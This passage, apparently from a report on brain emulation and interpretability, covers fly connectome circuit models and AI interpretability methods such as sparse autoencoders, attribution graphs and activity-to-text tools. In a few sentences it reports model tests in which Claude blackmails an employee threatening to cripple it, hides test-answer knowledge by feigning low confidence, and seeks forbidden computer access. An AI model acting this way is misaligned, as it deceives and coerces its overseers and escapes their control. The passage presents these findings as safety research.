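To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers removed neurons from the model one at a time and put a neuron back if the rhythm stopped without it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons between DNg100 and the motor neurons: two excitatory ones, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory one, I1. DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses. E1 excites E2 through 539, and E2 excites I1 through 71. I1 then inhibits both E1 and E2. Once they stop firing, I1 loses its input and stops too, so DNg100 can excite E1 again and the cycle repeats.

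Theorists had known for decades that one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron can produce a rhythm if the excitatory neuron also excites itself. Fly neurons rarely excite themselves, so the smallest likely circuit has two excitatory neurons that excite each other and one inhibitory neuron. Theory explains why such a circuit oscillates, and earlier experiments had shown where to start looking for it. The researchers used the map to identify the three neurons, even though DNg100 alone contacts more than 1,400. The model's rhythm also has about the same frequency as a real fly's steps, but that depends on the range of time constants the researchers chose.

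Two of the model's predictions held in headless flies. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly made them step faster, and activating DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied, produced rhythmic leg movements. The DNb08 result is the best example so far of using a wiring diagram to discover an unknown function, but the model predicted only a rhythm, and the movements looked more like a leg searching for a foothold than like walking. The researchers lack a way to target E1 and E2 genetically, so they have not yet tested their main prediction, that silencing either one in a fly will stop the stepping rhythm that DNg100 produces.

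With thousands of neurons to choose from, the circuit that researchers find depends partly on how they search. A second team, led by Salil Bidaye, found a different circuit from Pugliese and colleagues. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), it has five neurons, only one of which is among the three that Pugliese and colleagues identified. Two of the five belong to the circuit that their model found for DNb08. Bidaye's team began with experiments and used the results to narrow its search of the connectome. For example, its preprint, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, reports evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. The team's circuit includes a possible way for the left and right legs to alternate, which the simulated legs did not do. However, the team traced only direct connections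 from the command neurons, so it may have missed other parts of the circuit.

### One map can allow different activity

A map shows that two neurons form a loop but not what the loop does. The simplest example is a neuron that excites itself. Suppose its activity x fades with a time constant T when it receives no input, and that the feedback returns a fraction w of the activity:

T × dx/dt = −x + w × x = −(1 − w) × x

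If the feedback gain w is less than 1, the neuron's activity fades with a time constant of T/(1 − w), where T is the neuron's own time constant. At w = 0.8, that is five times T. At w = 1, the feedback cancels the decay and the neuron holds its activity indefinitely. At w = 1.2, the activity grows until it reaches the neuron's maximum rate.

The table uses a neuron with T = 20 milliseconds and 40 synapses onto itself. The gain is the number of synapses multiplied by the strength of each one, and the map does not show that strength.

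| Strength of each synapse | Feedback gain | Activity after 100 ms | Activity after 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.8 | 37% of the original | 14% |
| 0.025 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.030 | 1.2 | 272% | 739% |

Three neurons can look identical in a connectome but respond differently to input. In one, the activity caused by an input fades; in another, it persists; and in the third, any small input drives activity to its maximum. Two neurons that excite each other equally can also behave in any of these three ways.

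Measuring the connection strengths would help only if the measurements were very accurate. For activity to last with a time constant of 10 seconds, the gain must be within 0.2% of 1. Pugliese and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of around 10% in synapse counts alone. The fly's compass is less sensitive to such errors than a single neuron, because inhibition keeps the bump of activity at a stable size. But the bump would still fade if the excitation in the ring were too weak, so researchers needed recordings to show that the ring holds a heading.

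A neuron's threshold can matter just as much. A cell type called LC10e receives input from two of Seung's TmY types, which should respond to edges at different orientations. Suppose each edge contributes 1 unit of excitation. With a threshold of 0.5, LC10e would respond to either edge, but with a threshold of 1.5 it would respond only to both together and could detect corners. Seung suggests that it might detect corners but says this can't be determined from the wiring.

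Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general problem using two artificial networks. One, the teacher, stood for a real nervous system. The other, the student, had the same connections but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. The connections and the task often did not determine the activity, so a student could perform the teacher's task with different activity. This also happened in the fly vision models of Lappalainen and colleagues.

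Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons were enough to remove the ambiguity. When the student matched those neurons, the rest of its activity matched as well. According to a summary on the seminar site World Wide (2024), the theory can also rank neurons by how useful they would be to record. A few recordings are probably enough because each neuron's activity depends on many others through known connections, so a wrong value elsewhere in the network tends to alter the activity of the recorded cells. This is among the more encouraging results in the field for mice and humans, whose brains are too large to record completely, but it assumes that the modeller has the right equations and lacks only the values in them.

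Even without recordings, the wiring can reveal some general properties of the activity. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) calculated how many independent patterns the combined activity of a large random network contains. In their main model, this depends on only two numbers: how much the connection strengths vary, and how far a few dominant patterns account for the connections. These connection patterns are more dominant in the fly's central brain than in a random network. Clark and colleagues also found that such structure can strongly affect the activity of the whole network without being detectable in any single neuron. A modeller could use the theory to estimate how complex a brain's activity is, but not to work out what the activity means.

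### Different values, the same rhythm

The opposite problem is that quite different values can produce the same behaviour. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) is the best-known demonstration. It simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that moves part of a crab's or lobster's stomach, varying the synaptic strengths and the properties of each cell. About 450,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had almost indistinguishable output despite very different values.

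Later studies of other systems also found that similar activity can arise from very different synapses or ion channels. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares 47 successful models of a circuit in the hippocampus. Four of them had similar activity and did their task about equally well, but their synaptic strengths varied enormously. In one of these models, a connection was so weak that the cells it should have driven never fired. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, single model neurons with the same firing pattern often differed several-fold in how many ion channels of a given kind they had, which is similar to the variation in real neurons.

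Many sets of values will give a working model, but the model may respond differently from the animal when conditions such as temperature or drug dose change.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

The worm allows the most direct comparison between a wiring diagram and the signals in a living animal. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs in the worm, counting each direction separately.

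The signals did not spread as models based on the anatomy predicted. Some neurons affected others they were not directly connected to, but some of these effects disappeared in mutant worms that release hardly any neuropeptides. A number of the neuropeptide signals took less than a second, although neuropeptides are usually thought of as slow. The measured atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical map did.

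A model that includes only synapses leaves out the signals that neuropeptides carry outside them, and better estimates of synaptic strength would not fix this. Modellers could add these signals for the worm, because biologists know which of its neurons make many of the neuropeptides and which have receptors for them. Nobody has that information for every cell of a larger brain.

### Does structure alone explain more?

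Some recent work attributes more to the wiring. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) fed images through a model of the fly's eye into the FlyWire connectome, let the activity spread for three steps, and read the answer from the Kenyon cells. The network distinguished blue from yellow almost perfectly. It also identified which of two colours had more dots, with 64% accuracy when the ratio was 3 to 2 and 85% when it was 5 to 1 (chance is 50%).

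But the network relied on training as well as structure. In the main experiments, training set a separate strength for every connection and could turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. Correig-Fraga and colleagues also tested only whether the network's answers were right, not whether its activity matched recordings of real neurons. The best evidence that the wiring itself contributes is that the network reached 92% on the colour task before any connection had changed. That task is easy, though, because blue and yellow light enter the network through different cells.

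When the researchers reconnected the neurons at random, regardless of distance, the network told circles from stars with 70% accuracy, compared with 64% for the real wiring. Such a network would need far more cable than a fly's brain can hold, but a random network trimmed to the same total cable length as the real one still did better. The real wiring outperformed only a random network that also had the same mix of short and long connections. This is some evidence that the fly's wiring is efficient for its layout, but the researchers made only one random network of each kind, so the small differences could partly be luck.

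In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) ask which neurons are enough for a given task at a given tolerance for error. When they tested the three-neuron walking circuit on 32 new random draws of the unknown values, it produced a rhythm every time. It failed on every draw when they removed any one of the three neurons, and replacing a neuron with its counterpart of the same type on the other side of the body did not work either.

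This is consistent with Pugliese and colleagues' finding that silencing I1 in the full model did not stop the rhythm, because the full model contains other inhibitory neurons that can take over from I1, which the reduced circuit lacks. Mahdavi and colleagues identified one of these substitutes, which Pugliese and colleagues had also found in place of I1 when they used a female fly's connectome. A circuit with the substitute passed when the rhythm score was allowed to fall by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but failed when the limit was 0.05. So whether I1 is necessary depends on which other neurons are present and how good the rhythm has to be.

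Mahdavi and colleagues also searched a 176,422-neuron model of the male fly's whole nervous system. They kept all the sensory and motor neurons and found that 93 others were enough to reproduce the motor response to a loose standard, which allowed it to lose up to half of its quality. With only the sensory and motor neurons, the loss was 75%, and adding the 93 reduced it to 46%. In a smaller model, the input and output neurons alone reproduced 95% of the response, so finding that every other neuron was dispensable meant very little.

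Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all of these results describe simulators. The walking test is also partly circular, because Pugliese and colleagues had used the same simulator to find the circuit. The test confirms that the three neurons are enough in the model, but only experiments can show whether a fly uses them.

### What makes a circuit readable

The circuits that researchers have managed to work out all consist of cell types that repeat. Seung could average the inputs of 1,273 Dm3 cells, so a tracing mistake in one cell hardly mattered. The walking circuit recurs for all six legs and in the connectomes of two flies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one map.

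The spatial arrangement of neurons also helps show what they represent. Neighbouring Tm1 cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so mapping a Dm3 cell's inputs shows the pattern it should detect. In the compass, neurons are arranged round the ring in the order of the headings they represent. Rats also have neurons for heading, and their activity fits the ring model, but the cells are not physically arranged in a ring. Anyone studying a rat's connectome would have to work out the order from the connections, without knowing in advance that there was a ring to look for.

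The researchers also knew roughly what the circuit had to do. Pugliese and colleagues could discard thousands of neurons because they were looking for a rhythm and could measure one. Lappalainen and colleagues found in their tests on artificial networks that sparse wiring also helps.

A particular person's memories have few of these advantages. The synapses that store them differ from one person to the next, so researchers cannot average over many brains to remove errors. Nobody knows of a spatial order that would show which synapses hold the memory of a childhood home and which hold the memory of a song.

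## Are artificial neural networks easier to understand than brains?

Artificial neural networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can read every value in one, rerun it exactly and change any part. But researchers still cannot explain most of what a large network does. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* (2026), the researcher Thomas Fel prefers "glass box" to "black box", because everything inside is visible but nobody yet knows what it means.

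### What engineers decide and what training decides

A language model's developers choose its architecture, training data and objective, which is initially to predict the next word. They can explain most of these choices and usually write the explanations down, but the training program sets the weights.

Programmers write ordinary software for other programmers to read as well as for computers to run. For example, a programmer might put a shop's rule for free delivery in a function called "shipping_cost", with a comment that the marketing department set the minimum order at £50. The program would work without the descriptive name or the comment, but they help somebody find the rule later. Because the tax calculation is in a separate module, that person can change the minimum without affecting it.

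A network trained on the shop's past orders could learn the same rule, but the rule would be spread over many weights, such as 0.0137 and −0.482, and some of these might also help calculate the tax. Training changes weights only to reduce errors, and a network that mixes its calculations together can be just as accurate as one that keeps them separate.

Security researchers face a milder version of this problem when they reverse-engineer a program without its source code. The names and comments are gone, but the researchers can still look for the programmer's plan, whereas a trained network may not have a plan to find.

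### More features than units

Researchers began by asking what each unit responds to, and often found that a single unit responded to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and each feature is spread across several units. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something a person can name.

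The smallest example has two units, A and B, and three features: dogs, cars and music. Suppose that activity can be negative, as it can in parts of a language model. The network could give each feature a direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

dog = (1, 0),  car = (−0.5, 0.87),  music = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a car by calculating −0.5 × A + 0.87 × B and replacing any negative result with zero. It checks for the other two in the same way, using a different pair of numbers for each.

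| Features present | Unit A | Unit B | Dog reading | Car reading | Music reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are perfect, even though neither unit represents any one feature by itself. Unit A, for example, reacts to all three. When two features are present, both of their readings fall to half, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

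The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If three features are each present 1% of the time, independently of one another, then more than one is present in only about 1% of the cases where any are. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. Most things that a text could mention are absent from any given sentence, so a language model can use many overlapping features. It also has thousands of dimensions, enough for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

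Brains pose a similar problem, because one neuron can respond to several things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that theorists see this as useful because it makes a population of neurons more flexible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read out details of an animal's task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those details.

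### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a program might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to do this.

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the original network and record the activity x of one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from f.
4. Training reduces the sum of two penalties: the rebuilding error, and a charge for the values in f that are not zero.
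5. People or another AI model look at the texts that make each number in f largest, and give it a name.

The penalty in step 4 makes the list sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero at any moment. In the example above, the description of the activity (−0.5, 0.87) with the lowest penalty is "car, strength 1", so an autoencoder with three entries should recover the three original features.

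In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model in public use. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for topics ranging from immunology to coding errors. When the researchers added the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the model's activity at every word, the model mentioned the bridge in every answer. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes and is not merely correlated with bridges in the text.

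Even the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, missed some of the model's knowledge. Anthropic reported finding features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

Later work also made the features look less natural. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods. Hu and colleagues add that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same broader region of activity.

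Researchers have also trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, a control much like the shuffled connectomes used to test fly models. The usual summary scores often did not distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained model. Some features from trained models clearly reflect something learned, but a good average score doesn't prove that a given set of features does.

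### Attribution graphs

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how a network gets from a particular prompt to its answer, which a list of features does not show. To make one, researchers first train a stand-in for the network's layers of neurons. The stand-in works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's output from its input, and so copies a step of the calculation.

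The researchers then run a prompt through the stand-in. They add back whatever it gets wrong as separate error terms, and they hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines which earlier words the network draws on. Once these are fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, and every earlier feature contributes

its activity × the strength of its connection

The program draws an arrow for each contribution and deletes the weak ones. People then group similar features and read the result as a diagram. Finally, they suppress or boost some features in the original network to see whether the diagram predicted the effect.

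In Anthropic's best-known example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer this way.

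Anthropic said its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a successful graph explains the model's response to only one prompt. It treats attention patterns as fixed without explaining them, and its error terms may hide an important step.

### Networks trained to be simple

Another approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. In November 2025 OpenAI described small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so a unit that could have received input from 1,000 others received it from about one.

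To find the circuit for a task, the researchers switched off as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The circuits in sparse networks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in equally capable ordinary networks. Pugliese and colleagues used a similar method to search for the fly's walking circuit.

One task was to close quoted text in the programming language Python, which requires the same kind of quotation mark at both ends. One unit detected a quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double. A later part of the network copied the type from the opening mark to the end. A person can follow all of this, which is rare for anything a language model has learned.

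However, OpenAI estimated that such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of equal ability. Nobody has built a leading language model this way. Finding a small circuit that handles quotation marks also does not show that one exists for a task such as writing a legal argument.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped popularise superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for it. Cammarata re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. One could not have predicted this from the label "cats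 and cars", so the new label is better. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay two weeks later to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

Cammarata thinks most neurons start with one job and branch into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably call the combination arbitrary. In an early audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

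In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a direct measure of improvement. The two figures come from different models and counting methods. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata used newer AI tools on GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large improvement, although some of it may come from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

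*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because a label such as "V shape" describes what makes a neuron active, but a full explanation also has to include what the rest of the network does with that signal.

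Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so there are 47 billion pairs to check, not counting larger groups. Most pairs presumably do nothing special, but labeling each neuron does not reveal which pairs are exceptions.

Cammarata's essay is good evidence that single neurons are worth examining and that researchers gave up on them too early. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the detailed results for the largest models have yet to appear.

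### Translating activity into text

Other researchers now train one AI model to describe another's activity in ordinary language, instead of trying to list the other model's parts. In the simplest version, an interpreter model receives activity from the model under study, and training rewards it for correct statements about the text that model is processing or about hidden instructions.

But researchers can check those statements only where they already know the answer. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a way round this problem. One model, the verbaliser, turns the activity into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the original activity from that description alone. The two models are trained together and scored on how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. If the description omits something important, the reconstructor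 should get that part wrong.

The second Astral Codex Ten article gives an example from tests of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. The model had accidentally seen the answers to a test. The interpreter's description of its activity included the idea that too much confidence in the right answer would look suspicious, and the model then gave the right answer with low confidence. An investigator would want to know this, and could learn it without a diagram of the circuits involved.

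A related tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates how small changes in the network's activity partway through its processing would make it more or less likely to produce a given word later. It does this for each word and averages the results over about a thousand prompts. If somebody asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens finds "France" in the network's activity, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "France" with "China" in that activity changes the answer to China's currency. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readings by sorting the activity into clusters, doing a separate calculation for each, and discarding the clusters that gave poor results.

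These tools have limits that matter when safety depends on them. Astral Codex Ten points out that an interpreter is itself a network nobody understands, and that it tends to guess when it has no good answer. A description can also contain a false detail even if it sounds right and helps to rebuild the activity.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools on its deployed models, although the team does not think the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The work is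 urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes reveals less.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Two of the best-equipped teams in the world have therefore put full explanation aside for now, despite having complete access to the networks they study. This is a reason to doubt that complete access would make an emulated brain understandable.

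### Six advantages over neuroscience

The same access has still let AI researchers work much faster than neuroscientists. In Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau says that studying a handful of mouse neurons can take five years, while studying billions of signals from an artificial network takes minutes.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six reasons why artificial neural networks are easier to work on than brains. By then, Chris Olah had spent years examining InceptionV1, the image network containing the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The table adds to his list a column for emulations and, in the last row, a seventh advantage.

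| Advantage | Living brain | Emulation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording every neuron, for any number of inputs | No | Yes, for everything the model includes | Yes |
| Knowing all connections and their strengths | No | Visible in the model, but many strengths are assumed or fitted | Yes |
| Repeated weights, so fewer different units to study | Similar cells, but no exact copies | Only where the modeller assumes that cells share values | Yes |
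| Building the input that best activates a unit | Roughly, with an artificial network as a stand-in | Possible, but harder with spiking neurons | Yes |
| Silencing, forcing or editing any part | A few parts at a time, often with side effects | Yes | Yes |
| Everybody can study the same individual | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known objective | No | No | Yes |

An emulation has three of these advantages in full because it is software. An experimenter can record everything in it over as many identical runs as necessary, alter any part, and send copies to other laboratories. The Shiu model of the fly brain has 127,400 neurons and takes about five minutes to run on one processor thread. Silencing every neuron in turn, which no one could do with living flies, would therefore take 442 days on one thread, or less than 11 hours on 1,000.

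The weights stored in a trained network are its actual connection strengths. An emulation's weights are also easy to read, but many of them are the modeller's assumptions. In the Shiu model, for example, the researchers chose the strength of a synapse instead of measuring it, so even a perfect explanation of the model could be wrong about the fly.

Repeated weights greatly reduce the work of understanding an artificial network. An image network like InceptionV1 applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a detector for vertical edges on the left is a copy of the one on the right. Olah estimates that the early part of InceptionV1 has about 1,000 different neurons, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. Language models similarly use the same weights for every word position. The closest biological equivalent is the fly's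 eye, so Lappalainen and colleagues could treat all its cells of a given type as identical, but no one expects this to work for the neurons that store a person's memories.

To build the input that best activates a unit, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust it slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activity. If the result is a whole dog's head, the unit responds to more than an ear. The method works only if small changes in the input cause small changes in the unit's activity. A spiking neuron's output stays the same after most small changes, so researchers would need approximations or trial and error to use the method on a brain emulation. They would also need working simulated senses.

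The last row matters because a known objective narrows down what a network's parts might be doing. Training rewarded a language model for predicting text, so researchers can ask how a given part helps with that. They have no objective this specific for an emulation. Evolution favoured brains whose owners left descendants, but knowing this helps very little in working out what one neuron in an adult is for.

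Olah also mentions that experiments on artificial networks raise fewer moral questions than experiments on animals. An emulation might lose this advantage if it could suffer as the original could, and Olah already thought it worth asking whether artificial networks can suffer.

### What makes brains harder still

A faithful emulation would also keep the features of brains that make the usual methods fail, such as feedback. Brain regions excite and inhibit each other in loops, so the effect of any change comes back to where it started. In a typical language model, signals pass through the layers in one direction while the model computes its next word, and only the finished word returns as input.

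Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice preparing to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, the other side soon restored its activity to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. A researcher who tried only the first experiment might have concluded that the area did not matter. Trained networks can also make up for a missing part, but only in the layers that come after it.

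Brains are also harder to understand because the effect of a spike depends on when it arrives, whereas a unit in a language model has one value for each word. In the worked example with the Shiu model's equations, a neuron fired when its input spikes were 10 milliseconds apart, but never when they were 25 milliseconds apart. Many brain recordings capture only average activity, so they can miss such effects.

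Chemical signals can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Hunger alters how a fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, so a correct description of those neurons in a fed fly may be wrong once the fly gets hungry. Language models have nothing quite like this, although earlier text can strongly affect how they process later text.

Brains also never stop learning, so a neuron's role can drift within months. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it, so a feature that researchers label in March still has the same weights in June. Researchers could freeze an emulation's synapses while they study it, but the emulation could not form lasting memories during that time, and their explanation would start to go out of date once it resumed learning.

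### Are brains already more readable than AI?

The AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued around the start of 2022 that, despite all this, brains are more interpretable than current AI. Pope's argument starts with a thought experiment in which aliens give investigators a set of AI systems, all different, that nobody can pause or copy. The investigators have only 1960s technology and, for each system, ten electrodes so large that each one affects many units at once. Judging by the slow progress of AI interpretability when Pope was writing, they should learn almost nothing.

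In the 1950s, however, James Olds and Peter Milner worked under roughly these conditions and found places in a rat's brain where an electric current acts as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and researchers have found the effect in every vertebrate they have tried. Pope concludes that brains must be organised in a readable way, and suggests this may be because neurons have few connections compared with units in an artificial network, long-range signalling uses energy, and regions specialise. Evolution did not select for readability, so engineers who aim for it should be able to build systems that are more readable than brains.

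Much of the evidence supports Pope on localisation. He and his colleagues list a region of the human cortex that responds especially to faces and a network of regions for language. Patients who lose language through brain damage can often still reason, do arithmetic and find their way around. In rodents, experimenters have switched particular fear memories on and off by controlling the right neurons with light. But some regions take part in many tasks, and knowing where they are explains little.

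Pope's view of why brains are readable has also held up fairly well. OpenAI's sparse networks have smaller circuits because they have fewer connections, as Pope's reasoning predicts. Pope also suspected that larger networks would be easier to read because they have enough units to represent concepts separately. Cammarata reports that neurons in larger models tend to have narrower, more recognisable roles.

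However, the contrast with AI has weakened because researchers can now do to language models what Olds and Milner did to rats. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is one example. In another, Anthropic placed Claude in a fictional situation where it could blackmail an employee who planned to cripple it. Strengthening a pattern of activity associated with desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail the employee, and strengthening one associated with calm made it less likely.

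Such changes do not always work as expected. Claude Mythos sometimes tried to gain forbidden access to the computer it was running on, and features for security risks were active when it did. When Anthropic blocked those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. Stimulating a brain can mislead people in the same way if they know what a region responds to but not how the rest of the brain uses its signals.

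Crude stimulation may also work because brains are redundant, which does not make them easier to explain. A brain has to survive knocks and the death of individual cells, so many neurons share each important job. An electrode that affects thousands of them can therefore have a dependable effect, even if nobody knows what each one contributes. Current in a reward region makes a rat press a lever repeatedly, but it does not show what else the rat values or how it weighs one reward against another.

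Pope is therefore right about the large scale. Neurologists have spent more than a century working out which brain regions people need for speech, movement and sight, so investigators of a human emulation would start with a map that they lack for any new language model. They could use it to decide roughly where to look, but a cube of brain 3 millimetres wide contains about two million neurons, and the map shows almost nothing about what each of them does.

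## Do the tools that explain AI models work on networks taken from brains?

AI interpretability tools work on networks taken from brains, but they explain the network better than they explain the animal. In the most thorough test so far, they found many of the connections that mattered most in a model of fly vision. But copies of that model with the same wiring and training relied on different circuits, so an explanation that is right for one copy can be wrong for another copy or for the fly.

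### Checking the tools against every connection

In October 2026 Dhawan applied circuit-finding methods from AI research to flyvis, the network that combines the wiring of the fly's visual system with values trained on film clips. These methods are meant to identify which connections a network needs for a particular behaviour. The most reliable way is to remove each connection in turn, but a large language model has far too many connections for this, so researchers often use faster estimates. Flyvis has only 604 adjustable connection strengths, each shared by all the synapses from one cell type to another. Dhawan could therefore test every one and check the faster estimates against the results.

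The main behaviour was reporting which way a pattern of stripes moved. If M is the strength of the correct report in the intact model and M′ its strength without a given connection, the connection's effect is

(M − M′) / M

A connection whose removal lowers the report from 10 to 7 has an effect of 0.3. Dhawan measured all 604 effects for this behaviour and a second one, in the ten models with the best recorded scores.

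"Removing" a connection, however, can mean setting its signal to zero or holding it at its usual average. Suppose, for illustration, that connection A carries a signal that varies between 9 and 11 as the stripes pass, and connection B carries one that varies between 0 and 4. Setting A to zero takes away 10 units on average, and setting B to zero takes away only 2, so A looks more important. Holding each at its average takes away only the variation, which is larger in B, so B looks more important. Both results are correct, but the first method measures the effect of the whole signal and the second measures only the effect of its variation.

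The fast method that Dhawan tested, edge attribution patching, calculates how much the output would change if each connection became very slightly weaker, then extrapolates to complete removal. The usual version estimates the effect of setting a connection to zero. Dhawan also made a version that estimates the effect of holding the connection at an average taken from other clips, and made the same change to integrated gradients, a slower method that repeats the calculation at 20 strengths. Rank agreement in the table is 1 if a method puts the connections in the true order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

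| Method | Effect it estimates | Effect measured | Rank agreement | How many of the true top 20 it ranked in its own top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Set to zero | Set to zero | 0.89 | 10 |
| Edge attribution patching | Set to zero | Held at average | 0.13 | 10 |
| Edge attribution patching | Held at average | Held at average | 0.87 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | Held at average | Held at average | 0.48 | 10 |

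The fast method did well when it estimated the same kind of removal that Dhawan carried out. When the kinds of removal differed, it still found half of the 20 most important connections, whereas a random guess would find fewer than one. But its ranking was nearly useless, even among the top hundred or so connections. It would therefore have been reasonably good for finding candidates for an experiment, but its scores would have been badly misleading as measurements.

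Knowing the effect of each connection also did not reveal a circuit. Dhawan kept some connections, set all the others to zero, and tested the model on eight clips of moving stripes. When connections were added in order of their true importance, the model typically needed 320 of the 604 to get at least six clips right. A connection that has little effect alone can be essential once the connections that can substitute for it are removed.

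One search seemed to do far better because Dhawan held the discarded connections at their averages from the same clip, and these averages differed from clip to clip in a way that revealed the answer. In 16 of 20 cases, a few connections, typically four or five, appeared to be enough. But in 13 of those 16, the chosen connections included no route from the model's photoreceptors to its motion output, so they could not have passed on anything about the stripes. The mistake might have taken longer to notice in an ordinary AI model, but it was easy to spot in flyvis because a visual signal has to start at the eye.

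### Fifty models and several circuits

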